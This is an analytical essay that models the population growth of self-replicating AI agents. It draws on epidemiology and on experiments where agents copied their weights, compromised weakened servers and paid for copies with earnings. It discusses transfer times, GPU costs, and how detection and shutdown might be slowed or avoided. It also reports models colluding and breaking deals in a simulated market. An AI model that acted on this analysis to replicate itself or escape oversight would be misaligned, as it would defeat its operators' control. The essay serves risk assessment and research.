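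*Ancestral reproductive bias in branching processes* (Cheek and Johnston, 2022) gives the rate of such events. Each agent starts copies at rate $b$, but in a large population the events occur along a sampled line at rate $2b$, because each event leaves two agents and the line can pass through either. In the example, a line therefore has about two copying events a day, one of which passes it to a new copy. The rate is lower while the lineage is small. Without deaths, the paper's formula gives an average of 18 events in the first ten days instead of 20. The number of events also varies by chance between lines. After 30 days, a typical line has about 60 events, with a standard deviation of nearly 8.

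The table gives the results in days. Every row uses $b = 1$ and $d = 0.2$ per day unless otherwise noted.

| Case | $R_0$ time | Mean parental age | Cohort mean | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 2.0 | 1 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Deaths are rare ($d = 0.01$) | 4.7 | 1 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Computers have run out ($b = 0.2$) | 5 | 5 | 5 | No growth |
| Half-day delay | 3.0 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
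| Both products count as new | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The last row describes the same population, but $R_0$ falls from 5 to 1.67 because each "individual" now ends in either a copying event or a shutdown. Five out of six end in a copying event, which leaves two new individuals. If there were no deaths, $R_0$ would be 2 and the $R_0$ time would equal the doubling time. This is why microbiologists can often use the doubling time of a healthy culture as its generation time.

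For agents, doubling time and mean parental age can differ widely if shutdowns are frequent. A population with $b = 3$ and $d = 2.2$ per day has the same doubling time as the main example, but its mean parental age is only 8 hours.

### The generation interval in epidemiology

Infections overlap too. Epidemiologists define the generation interval as the time between the infection of one person and the infection of someone whom that person infects. For agents, this is the copy interval. Let $g(a)$ be the distribution of these intervals over the whole course of an infection, or the whole life of an agent. Wallinga and Lipsitch divide $l(a)m(a)$ by $R_0$ to get $g(a)$, and the Euler-Lotka equation becomes

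$$\frac{1}{R_0} = \int_0^\infty e^{-ra}\, g(a)\, da$$

The average of $g(a)$ is the cohort mean. Converting a growth rate into $R_0$ requires more than this mean, because $R_0$ also depends on how widely the intervals vary. If the intervals are exponentially distributed, as they are for agents with constant $b$ and $d$, then $R_0 = 1 + r\Gamma$. If they are all the same length, then $R_0 = e^{r\Gamma}$, the highest value possible for a given growth rate and average interval.

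The choice of formula makes little difference for influenza. Wallinga and Lipsitch combined the growth rate of the 1918 pandemic in US cities, 0.20 per day, with an average interval of 2.85 days from a Japanese household study. The two formulas give an $R_0$ of 1.57 and 1.77, and the observed distribution of intervals gives 1.73. For hepatitis C, with an average interval of about 20 years, the formulas give 2.9 and 6.8. For the agents in the main example, they give 5 and 55. Wallinga and Lipsitch found that assuming equal intervals overstates $R_0$ by less than 5% if the standard deviation of the intervals is below 46% of the doubling time. Influenza easily meets this condition. The agents do not, because their intervals have a standard deviation of 5 days and their population doubles every 0.87 days.

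Measured intervals can also mislead, because they depend on the stage of the epidemic. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* (Champredon and Dushoff, 2015) distinguishes the intrinsic interval, which describes how infectious a person is at each time after infection, from the backward interval, which investigators get by asking newly infected people who infected them and when that person was infected. Early in an epidemic, backward intervals are short because most infectious people caught the disease recently. In a simulated epidemic with an average intrinsic interval of 8.3 days, the average backward interval began near zero and ended far above 8.3 days, because most of the people still infectious at the end had been infected long before.

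A security team that logged the parent's age whenever a new copy started would be measuring backward intervals. In the main example, these would average 1 day. If the team put this average into $R_0 = 1 + r\Gamma$, it would get 1.8 instead of 5. Stopping the spread would require preventing more than 80% of copies, but the team might conclude that preventing half would be enough.

### Which definition to use

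The growth rate or the doubling time, not a generation time, is the right measure for predicting how many agents there will be next week. The mean parental age is the right measure for converting change per generation into change per day, as in the breeders' formula, because, as Bienvenu and colleagues show, it is the average time between reproductive events as one follows a genealogy back through the population. In the main example, a line of descent goes through about 30 generations in 30 days, whereas the cohort mean would give 6.

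Animal breeders use a measure similar to the mean parental age for the same purpose. The pedigree-analysis program *PedXylo* averages the ages of parents at the birth of offspring that go on to breed. Even small differences in method affect the result. For a single breeding population, *Selective advantage of implementing optimal contributions selection* reports a generation time of 368 days based on parents' average age at their first offspring, 415 days based on their average age at their first selected offspring, and 468 days based on how long the population takes to renew its gene pool.

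The mean parental age is also the right measure of generation time for selection. Öcal and Stumpf show that a variant's advantage per generation is approximately its extra growth rate multiplied by the mean generation length on surviving lines. A variant that cuts its death rate from 0.2 to 0.15 per day grows faster by 0.05 per day, which is a 5% advantage per generation if a generation is 1 day. Using the cohort mean of 5 days would give 25%.

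Their formula also shows how much of a disadvantage delay is. At a growth rate of 0.8 per day, a variant that makes all its copies one hour later needs about 3.3% more of them to make up for the delay. In a full population the growth rate is zero, so small delays are no disadvantage and only the number of copies matters. Selection for speed should therefore be strongest while the population is spreading and weaken as computers run out.

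Caswell and colleagues prefer the cohort mean as a measure of the time scale of a life history, because it is a property of an individual over its lifetime. That makes sense for animals, which all die. For agents, the cohort mean is useful for questions about one agent, such as how long investigators should expect a known agent to go on producing copies, and it is the right average to use in Wallinga and Lipsitch's formula. But it is a poor guide to the pace of a population in which agents rarely stop. The $R_0$ time is mainly useful for converting between $R_0$ and growth, and it too can become very long when deaths are very rare.

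### When the birth rate varies

If $b$ varies randomly between agents and copies don't inherit their parent's rate, the formulas still work with the average $b$. Suppose half of all new agents start 1.5 copies a day and the other half start 0.5. The Euler-Lotka equation depends only on the average number of copies started at each age, so the growth rate is still 0.8 per day and the mean parental age is still 1 day.

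If copies inherit the rate, the average soon becomes meaningless. The fast agents grow at 1.3 per day and the slow ones at 0.3. If they start in equal numbers, the fast agents outnumber the slow ones by about 22,000 to 1 after ten days, and the mean parental age approaches 0.67 days. Öcal and Stumpf describe the same effect in an epidemic model where strains differ in how soon they become infectious. When the difference is heritable, faster strains make up a growing share of cases, so averages based on a typical starting strain underestimate the spread.

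Some such variation seems likely. In the simulation that recorded minimal mortality, most agents reproduced as soon as they had roughly the minimum energy required, but others saved up much more first. The simulation did not establish whether offspring would inherit these habits. If they did, one would have to calculate a generation time for each type, or use a model in which parents of each type produce offspring of several types. In such a model, $R_0$ loses its simple meaning. In an example from Caswell and colleagues, individuals born large leave 16 times as many offspring as those born small, and the $R_0$ of 1.17 describes neither group.

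Access to computers also matters. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* points out that Wallinga and Lipsitch's equation assumes random mixing, which for agents would mean that every agent is equally able to reach any free computer. An agent confined to one company's network would quickly run out of places to put copies, even if there were plenty elsewhere.

Changes over time cause a different problem, because the ages in the population take a while to adjust. Suppose the computers in the main example suddenly run out, so that $b$ drops from 1 to 0.2 per day. The formula for the mean parental age jumps from 1 day to 5, but the actual parents are no older than they were a moment before. A week later their average age is only 4.0 days. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* explicitly assumes that transmission changes slowly compared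 with the mean generation time, and the formulas here need the same condition.

Agents that start shortly before the drop have unusually short copy intervals. One that starts a day before it makes its copies at an average age of 3.1 days instead of 5, because it makes so many of them on its first day. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (2007) proves a related result for infections: when several infectious people could infect the same person, the average interval shortens because only the first contact counts. Competition for the last free computers would similarly shorten agents' copy intervals, so intervals measured at that stage would be shorter than those in both the earlier growth and the full population that follows.

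The birth rate could also rise with the number of agents, which ecologists call an Allee effect. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff. Below such a threshold agents stop faster than they copy themselves, and above it they multiply, so there is no single growth rate to put into the Euler-Lotka equation. In practice, researchers can instead simulate the population, or keep records of a real one, and average the parents' ages over a stated period.

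## How long it takes to copy an agent and start the copy

The calculations above assumed that each agent started one copy a day. In experiments, agents have made working copies in under an hour when the next machine was ready. But when researchers let agents spread through a test network for a week, the agents averaged roughly four days of running time per copy. On a fast connection, sending the files explains very little of this difference. Most of it comes from obtaining a machine, failed attempts and slow thinking.

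### The steps of making a copy

The parent has to obtain a machine, transfer the files, install the software that runs the model, load the model into memory, check that the copy responds, and hand over a task. Some of these steps can overlap, such as installing software while the weights are still transferring, so adding up their times slightly overestimates the total.

The copy interval also includes any time the parent spends on other things before it starts copying. An agent that answers email for a week and then copies itself in an hour has a copy interval of a week and an hour. The experiments leave out this time because researchers have the agents start copying right away.

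How long it takes to install software is hard to predict, since the parent may learn what is missing only when the model fails to start. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, deliberately left some necessary packages off the list they gave their agents, so the agents had to work out what to add. In tests by Air and colleagues, agents running Qwen3.6-27B got the weights onto the new machine in 27 runs but started the model in only 16 of them.

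Loading a model usually takes seconds or minutes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 768 MB model on a cheap single-board computer and got the first answer 3.5 seconds after starting it. A 54 GB model on a disk that reads 200 MB per second would take four and a half minutes to load.

An agent can check that a copy works by asking the new model a single question, and many copies fail this check. When Air and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 install an open model on another machine, the model started in 26 runs but answered in only 6. With Opus 4.6, it started in 34 and answered in 29. Skipping the check would save a little time but leave many copies that don't work.

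### Transfer time

The time to send a file is its size divided by the bandwidth. File sizes are in bytes and bandwidths in bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

where $S$ is the size in gigabytes, $B$ the bandwidth in gigabits per second and $t$ the time in seconds. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills 54 GB. Sending it at 1 Gbit/s takes 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes.

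| Files | Size | At 20 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity files | 50 KB | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Compressed model, 1 billion parameters | 768 MB | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Compressed model, 27 billion parameters | 15 GB | 1.7 hours | 2 minutes |
| The same model at 16 bits | 54 GB | 6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Air and colleagues' agents copied it | 119 GB | 13 hours | 16 minutes |
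| Very large model | 1 TB | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours |

Speeds near 1 Gbit/s are common between servers, while home upload speeds are closer to 20 Mbit/s. Connections are often slower than advertised, and the slower end limits the speed of the transfer.

A parent's copies also share its upload bandwidth. At 20 Mbit/s, an agent can send the 54 GB model at most four times a day, no matter how many machines are available. This limit doesn't apply if the copies download a public model from a library instead.

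### Thinking time

An agent has to generate text between actions, and on weak hardware that can take longer than the transfer. In one successful trial by Pan and colleagues, the agent needed 32 steps, each with one query to the model. If the model generates 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, generating all the text takes 8 minutes at 13 tokens per second, the speed Saxton measured, and 4.6 hours at 0.39 tokens per second.

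The slower speed comes from Zhou and Freeman, who ran a 26-billion-parameter model on a network of Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). No single box could hold the model, so the researchers split it across 15.

This also makes a machine harder to obtain, because each copy of such an agent needs 15 more boxes. If the agent gained control of a new box every 6 hours, it could start a copy only every 3.75 days.

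### Copying when the next machine is ready

RepliBench, the 2025 test suite, doesn't measure how long it takes to copy an agent and start the copy, because its 86 tasks cover the steps separately and Black and colleagues never had an agent perform them all in one run. Its scores also tend to overstate how readily agents succeed, because an agent passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but an agent with a 7% chance per try would reach 50% under this rule and would need about 15 tries for each success. On the UK AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability, which Air and colleagues cite, models' scores rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

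Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process. They combined 32 models with the same simple scaffold and gave each agent ten trials. The agent received credentials for a second container (an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer) on the same physical server. It had to move its files there, install and start its model, and start its own agent program. A trial counted as a success if the new agent answered a greeting.

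Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The best two, running Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. An agent running Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 3.

Pan and colleagues stopped each trial after 2 hours if the model had more than 30 billion parameters and after 40 minutes otherwise. They chose these limits mainly to allow for file transfer. Every successful copy therefore took less than the limit, but an agent that would have finished five minutes late counted as a failure. Counting slow copies as failures makes the success rates too low and makes copying look faster than it is.

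Air and colleagues at Palisade Research timed a longer sequence. They started an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada, with weakened servers as targets in the United States, Finland and India. The agent copied itself to the American server, that copy made the next one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. Across all their experiments, they put the time per copy at 30 to 60 minutes.

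How much of the 54 minutes was file transfer depends on the connections. At 1 Gbit/s, sending 54 GB would have taken 7 minutes and left 47 for everything else. The average speed can't have been much below 134 Mbit/s, because at that speed the transfer alone would have filled the whole interval. (This assumes that the agents sent the weights at 16 bits per parameter.)

### What failed attempts add

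The 54 minutes are the time for a copy that works. In single-copy tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in only a third of its attempts, again leaving out refusals. If a success takes $t_s$, a failure takes $t_f$ and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average time until a working copy starts is

$$t_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,t_f$$

because an agent fails $(1-p)/p$ times on average before its first success. With $p = 1/3$ there are two failures per success. If a failure takes as long as a success, a working copy takes 2.7 hours on average. If the agent notices its failures after 10 minutes, it takes 1.2 hours.

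The success rate can matter much more than the speed of each attempt. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If successful and failed attempts both took 45 minutes, a copy onto the third machine would take about 12 hours on average. If failed attempts took only 10 minutes, the average would be a little over 3 hours. The machines were different and posed different problems, so the decline from 19% to 6% doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation.

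On the third machine, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs. A refusal takes hardly any time, but it ends that line of descent unless the agent or a person tries again.

For the agents at Fudan, the time limits put an upper bound on the average time per working copy. Each attempt by the Qwen2.5-32B agent lasted at most 2 hours, and 70% succeeded, so the average was at most 2.9 hours. The bound for the agent with 14 billion parameters is lower, at 2.2 hours, because its time limit was shorter, even though it succeeded less often.

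Copies could also get better at copying. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies in Zhou and Freeman's tests, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. At 84%, each success takes an average of 1.2 attempts, down from 2.2. The notes are identity files in the sense used here, so later copies inherit the improvement, and the notes take almost no time to transfer. If the improvement holds outside the test, a lineage's copy interval could shorten over its first few generations without any change to the weights.

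### Spreading through a network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, the agent searched for and chose its next machine itself, unlike in the experiments described so far. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, all with known weaknesses. They repeated this 15 times and let each run continue for seven days without human help. The agents started copies on an average of 20.4 machines per run. The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations and reached 7 in two of the runs.

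Across the 15 runs, the agents made 954 attempts, and 306 (32%) produced a running copy. Gaining control of the machine was much harder than starting a copy. Agents gained control in 36% of attempts and then started a copy 88% of the time, with the help of tools the researchers had written for that purpose. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model queries each target required.

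Reaching half the network took about five days. If the number of copies rose steadily to 16.5 by the end of day five and then to 20.4 by day seven, and no agent stopped, the founder and its copies would have run for a total of about 2,000 hours. The copy interval would then be 100 hours of running time, or about four days, compared with 54 minutes in the chain across four countries.

The population grew almost linearly at first and then slowed, whereas a population in which every agent copies itself at a constant rate grows exponentially. A new copy appeared somewhere in the network about every 7 hours, whether there were two agents or ten. The population therefore had no single doubling time, since it took about 7 hours to go from one agent to two and more than two days to go from 8 to 16.

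One likely reason is that the agents were using up the easy machines. Another is that they shared a fixed amount of computing power. All 15 runs used the same pool of 30 graphics processors, or two per run, regardless of how many agents were sending it queries. If the processors were busy, ten agents could hardly do ten times as much computation as one. Guan and colleagues warn that this setup may make their times too short, because an attacker with a single processor would have a bottleneck at the start. Late in a run, the times could instead be too long, since five machines in the network would have had processors of their own.

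With the pool, copies also did not have to install the model. In a separate test, agents succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to set up the model and a working copy on a machine with its own processor. On the 28 machines without a processor of their own, a copy had to send its queries elsewhere. Such copies are separate agents, but they would all stop working if the last processor went offline.

Zhou and Freeman tested spread on a smaller scale, with eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Agents running GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman also forecast a doubling time of days for small models on household devices. If that means three days, and agents rarely stop, each agent would start a copy every 4.3 days on average. This is very close to the figure from the Toronto network, but probably by luck, because the forecast is for exponential growth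 and growth in the Toronto network was not exponential.

### Why the longest chain looks too fast

Dividing seven days by 5.1 generations gives 33 hours per generation in the Toronto experiment, a third of the 100 hours above. The figure is lower because the longest line of descent is the one in which copies happened to start early. Estimating the human generation time from the family with the most generations since 1800 would also give too low a figure, because many people in that family became parents as teenagers.

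Estimating the generation time from the agent furthest from the founder gives too low a figure. Suppose each agent starts copies at random, at an average rate of one a day, and never stops. After ten days there are about 22,000 agents on average. A typical one is 10 generations from the founder, which gives the correct generation time of 1 day. But the furthest is roughly 20 generations away, so an investigator who divided 10 days by 20 would get 12 hours. The error grows slowly with time and approaches a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

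A chain of three copies has a similar problem even without side branches, because it records only attempts that worked. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, as in the single-copy tests, only one chain in 27 would make three copies without a failure. Air and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent launched the next copy's attempt without help from the researchers' software. In 2 of 32 runs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B got as far as producing a copy that responded. The chain across four countries is good evidence that agents can make a copy in 54 minutes, but it tells us little about how long they usually take.

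### What the test conditions leave out

Researchers had made all of these machines easy to take over. Each target in the Palisade tests had a single simple flaw and no defenses. The agents had to find the flaw themselves, but their instructions named the machine. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find a reachable, vulnerable server with a suitable graphics processor, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck in the real world. The Toronto network was more varied, but every machine in it had at least one weakness and none had active security software.

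Nolan quotes a sharper version of this criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating-system project Rocky Linux, who called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The criticism is fair about timing, and Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the results as an upper bound. It is weaker against the claim that a model can install and start a copy, because the model had to do both in the test.

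The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator from Palisade that extrapolates what would happen if agents could spread as effectively in the real world as in the laboratory. That assumption leaves out the step that took most of the time in Toronto.

Other features of the tests make copying look slower than it could be. Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds and did no special training. Guan and colleagues used an open model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor. Once their agents had found a weakness, most failures came from faulty code, and newer models write better code. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their historical rate. All the figures below could therefore fall quite soon, although better defenses would raise them again.

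| Evidence | How the agent got its machine | Time for a successful copy | Average time per working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | Researchers supplied it | Under 2 hours | At most 2.9 hours |
| Pan and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | Researchers supplied it | Under 40 minutes | At most 2.2 hours |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Weakened machine at a known address | 54 minutes | 1.2 to 2.7 hours |
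| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third machine | Weakened machine at a known address | 30 to 60 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Guan and colleagues | Agent chose among 33 weak machines | Not separately known | About 100 hours |
| Zhou and Freeman | Household devices (forecast) | Not separately known | About 4 days, if doubling takes 3 |

The first four rows show roughly how long the later steps take, from file transfer to handing over the task, plus a little time for an easy machine. I would not use them as the copy interval of an agent that has to look for machines. The last two rows are better for that, but they are much rougher.

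### Large files and conspicuous traffic

Security experts object that models are so large that copying one across a network would be slow and easy to notice. The slow transfer would lengthen the copy interval, and the death rate would rise if somebody noticed the transfer and shut down the parent or the copy.

The size of the model files causes trouble in practice. When agents running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B tried to copy themselves to the second machine, they found the model files in 49 runs but finished transferring them in only 22. Air and colleagues list transfer timeouts among the usual causes of late failures. Sending the 119 GB over a home connection would take 13 hours even if nothing went wrong.

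Air and colleagues also agree that defenders could recognize a self-copying agent by its large transfers. But they point out that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, during which an agent could make many copies. That median covers intrusions in general, but a large transfer might well trigger an alarm on the first evening in an office network that rarely sends out more than a few gigabytes.

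The usual reply is that models are getting smaller. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, fills about 4.5 GB and takes half an hour to send from a home connection. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model of that size got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. An agent that rents its model and sends only its identity files doesn't have to copy the model at all, but it depends on the company that runs the model.

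But smaller models also fail more, as they did in Zhou and Freeman's end-to-end tests. Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. Whether a smaller model shortens the copy interval therefore depends on the connection. The 54-minute copy includes 7 minutes for the transfer and has a one-in-three chance of success. Replacing its 54 GB model with the 4.5 GB one would save less than 7 minutes per attempt between fast servers, and a drop in the success rate from 33% to 29% would cancel that gain. Over a home connection, it would save five and a half hours per attempt, and the smaller model would be faster overall as long as it succeeded more than about 6% of the time. (This assumes that both models run equally fast and that each attempt includes a full transfer.) Small models should therefore matter most on household devices, where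 large ones could hardly be transferred.

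## How money limits the time between copies

In the experiments described so far, the agents didn't pay for the machines they ran on. An agent that pays for its own computing has to save enough money before it can start a copy, which can take far longer than the copying itself.

Suppose an agent earns $y$ dollars a day, costs $c$ dollars a day to run and needs $K$ dollars to start a copy. Its birth rate is then limited by its surplus:

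$$b \le \frac{y-c}{K}$$

If $y$ is below $c$, the agent can't start any copies, and it stops running when its savings are gone. The formula gives a maximum because it assumes that the agent spends its whole surplus on copies and can always find a machine to rent.

For example, an agent might rent a GPU (the type of processor that runs most models) at $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and earn $50 a day. Starting a copy costs $36 for its first day of rent. With a surplus of $14 a day, the agent can afford one copy every 2.6 days. Transferring a 54 GB model to the copy over a fast connection takes 7 minutes, or about 0.2% of that time. A faster connection would make no noticeable difference, but earning an extra $14 a day would halve the time between copies.

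### Rental prices in late 2026

Renting an H100, a standard Nvidia data-center GPU, costs much more than $1.50 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At either price, an agent earning $50 a day loses money and never starts a copy.

Older and smaller cards are far cheaper. On December 3, *Cloud GPU Rental*, a price-comparison page that earns commissions from some providers, listed cards with 24 GB of memory from $0.16 an hour. The table uses some of the page's slightly higher prices and assumes that starting a copy always costs one day's rent.

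| Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per day | Time per copy if the agent earns $50 a day | Income needed for a copy every 2.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | $0.22 | $5 | 2.8 hours | $7 a day |
| A6000, 48 GB | $0.53 | $13 | 8 hours | $18 a day |
| Four RTX 3090s, 96 GB | $0.65 | $16 | 11 hours | $22 a day |
| The example above | $1.50 | $36 | 2.6 days | $50 a day |
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | $66 | Never | $91 a day |
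| H100, advertised | $3.53 | $85 | Never | $118 a day |

On the cheapest card, money hardly limits the time between copies, because making a working copy took an estimated 1.2 to 2.7 hours even when the next machine was easy to get. But the table assumes the same income on every card, which favors the cheap ones. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model fits on an RTX 3090 but would probably earn less than a larger model on better hardware.

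Small price changes have a large effect on the time between copies when an agent is close to breaking even. If the rent in the example rose by 30%, the time per copy would go from 2.6 days to 15. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a slightly larger rise for one-year H100 contracts, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An agent earning $50 a day could have started a copy every 4.4 days at the old price but couldn't have started any at the new one.

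Money didn't guarantee a machine either. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026. By September, customers were renting 90% of the listed capacity for the A100, the H100's predecessor, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. The shortage may be easing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the autumn.

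### Waiting for the first payment

One day's rent is enough to start a copy only if the copy earns money from its first day. If its first client pays after two weeks, the parent has to provide 14 days of rent, or $504, which takes 36 days to save at $14 a day. The agent in the earlier example that edited its prompt to ask clients for payment in advance might therefore have shortened the time between copies in its lineage more than any improvement in file transfer could.

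Saving also changes the generation time, because a new agent starts with no surplus. Let $\tau = K/(y-c)$ be the time it takes to save for one copy. The agent starts its copies at ages $\tau$, $2\tau$, $3\tau$ and so on, if it runs that long, and the Euler-Lotka equation becomes a sum:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} e^{-(r+d)k\tau} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{-(r+d)\tau} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Half of all new copies then come from parents making their first copy, a quarter from parents making their second, and so on. The mean parental age is therefore $2\tau$.

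In the example, the generation time is 5.1 days, although each agent starts a copy every 2.6 days. With a death rate of 0.2 per day, the population doubles about every 10 days. The simpler model, in which agents start copies at random from the moment they begin running, would have given a doubling time of 3.7 days.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a lineage to support itself. Each agent's expected income must cover its costs, including failed attempts and transaction fees, and the lineage must start new agents faster than others shut them down. For agents that save steadily, the second condition means that more than half of new agents must survive long enough to pay for a copy. About 60% do in the example. If saving takes 36 days, fewer than one in a thousand do, and the lineage dies out even though every agent in it makes a profit.

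### Paying per token

An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet pays for the tokens it reads and writes. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour for the cheap model MiniMax M2.5 under certain configurations, so an agent running nonstop would spend about $24 a day. If it earned the same $50 a day and starting a copy still cost $36, it could afford a copy about every 1.4 days.

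The agent's costs depend heavily on which model it uses. Ornn estimates that the cheapest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) completes a task for roughly a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. At five times the price, the agent would spend $120 a day and lose $70. It could reduce its losses by working less, because it pays almost nothing while it waits, whereas a rented GPU costs the same when idle. Whether an agent that pays per token makes money therefore depends mainly on whether each job earns more than its tokens cost.

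*AutoDataBench* (2026) measured that cost for one kind of work, writing tasks that other models can train on. At September 2026 list prices, the tokens for one usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the model. These figures include the money spent on rejected tasks, which an agent would have to cover itself if its clients paid only for work they accepted. If a client paid $15 per accepted task, an agent on the cheapest model could pay for a $36 copy after four tasks, while an agent on the most expensive model would lose $12.69 per task.

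Price was a poor guide to model quality. Two models had almost the same score, but one cost 2.3 times as much per usable task. The models differed much less in speed than in cost. An agent limited by money could therefore considerably shorten the time between copies by switching to a cheaper model in its settings, and its copies could inherit the change.

Agents that run their own model can cut costs by sharing a GPU. Ornn's figures imply that an H100 can generate roughly 1,000 tokens per second when it serves many requests at once. If each agent needs 50 tokens per second, twenty agents could share the card for about $3.30 a day each, but all twenty would stop if the rental ended.

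### What agents have earned

There is little evidence on how much agents can earn, but the evidence has improved quickly. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, although legal mistakes and manipulation by customers were still problems. By June 2026, the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

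These businesses still needed people. Andon Labs, which set up the first machine, had installed seven by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025*. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but they could ask the company's staff to restock the machines for a fee. An independent agent would also have to pay for such help, and its customers might be less forgiving than the employees of AI companies.

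Simulations give clearer figures. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, models run a vending business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version with dishonest suppliers and other disruptions. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three models competed on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which works out to at most $31 a day.

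Online work has produced similar sums. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. The models of late 2026 would probably complete more. A typical agent may earn less than the blogging agent did, because people tend to report successes.

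An income of $29 to $31 a day wouldn't cover the $36 of rent in the example, let alone the rent on an H100. It would cover the rent on an A6000, and $29 a day would pay for a copy every 19 hours. But Claude Opus 5 is a closed model, so nobody can run it on a rented A6000, and it is unclear whether a model that fits on one could earn as much.

Income per agent would probably also fall as a lineage grew. The blog posts earned about ten cents each, but a hundred copies would publish 200,000 posts a week, and each post would probably get less attention. In the simulated street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon charged less than that itself. Copies selling the same service could easily undercut one another too, so a lineage might run out of customers long before it ran out of computers.

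### METR's analysis of rogue replication

Money has been part of this debate from the start, since the 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation included earning it. Pan and colleagues identify the team behind that definition as the nonprofit METR, which analyzed rogue replication in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites METR for the view that replication differs from other dangerous capabilities because it could let AI systems operate beyond human control.

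The survey argues that shutting down servers would stop working once agents could replicate reliably. This is less clear for agents that rent their servers, because clients, payment services and cloud providers can cut off an agent's income or refuse its money without finding every copy. Some researchers who take rogue replication seriously accept that the world could keep such agents away from most GPUs, and that this would get easier over time. Others aren't convinced that replication alone is a threat but worry about agents that can also improve themselves.

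The 2025 survey described replication as some way off, because GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while replication, according to the survey, required the ability to do tasks lasting weeks. Copying needed much less than that, at least in the simplified tests of 2026, but running a business that can pay for copies may still require weeks of reliable work.

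METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without authorization. A rogue agent inside one of these companies would use the company's computers, so it would not have to pay for its own.

### Computing that nobody pays for

An agent that uses a computer without the owner's knowledge pays no rent, and neither does its copy. How fast it can find machines, rather than its income, then limits how often it copies itself. In the Toronto network, finding machines took the agents about 100 hours of running time per copy.

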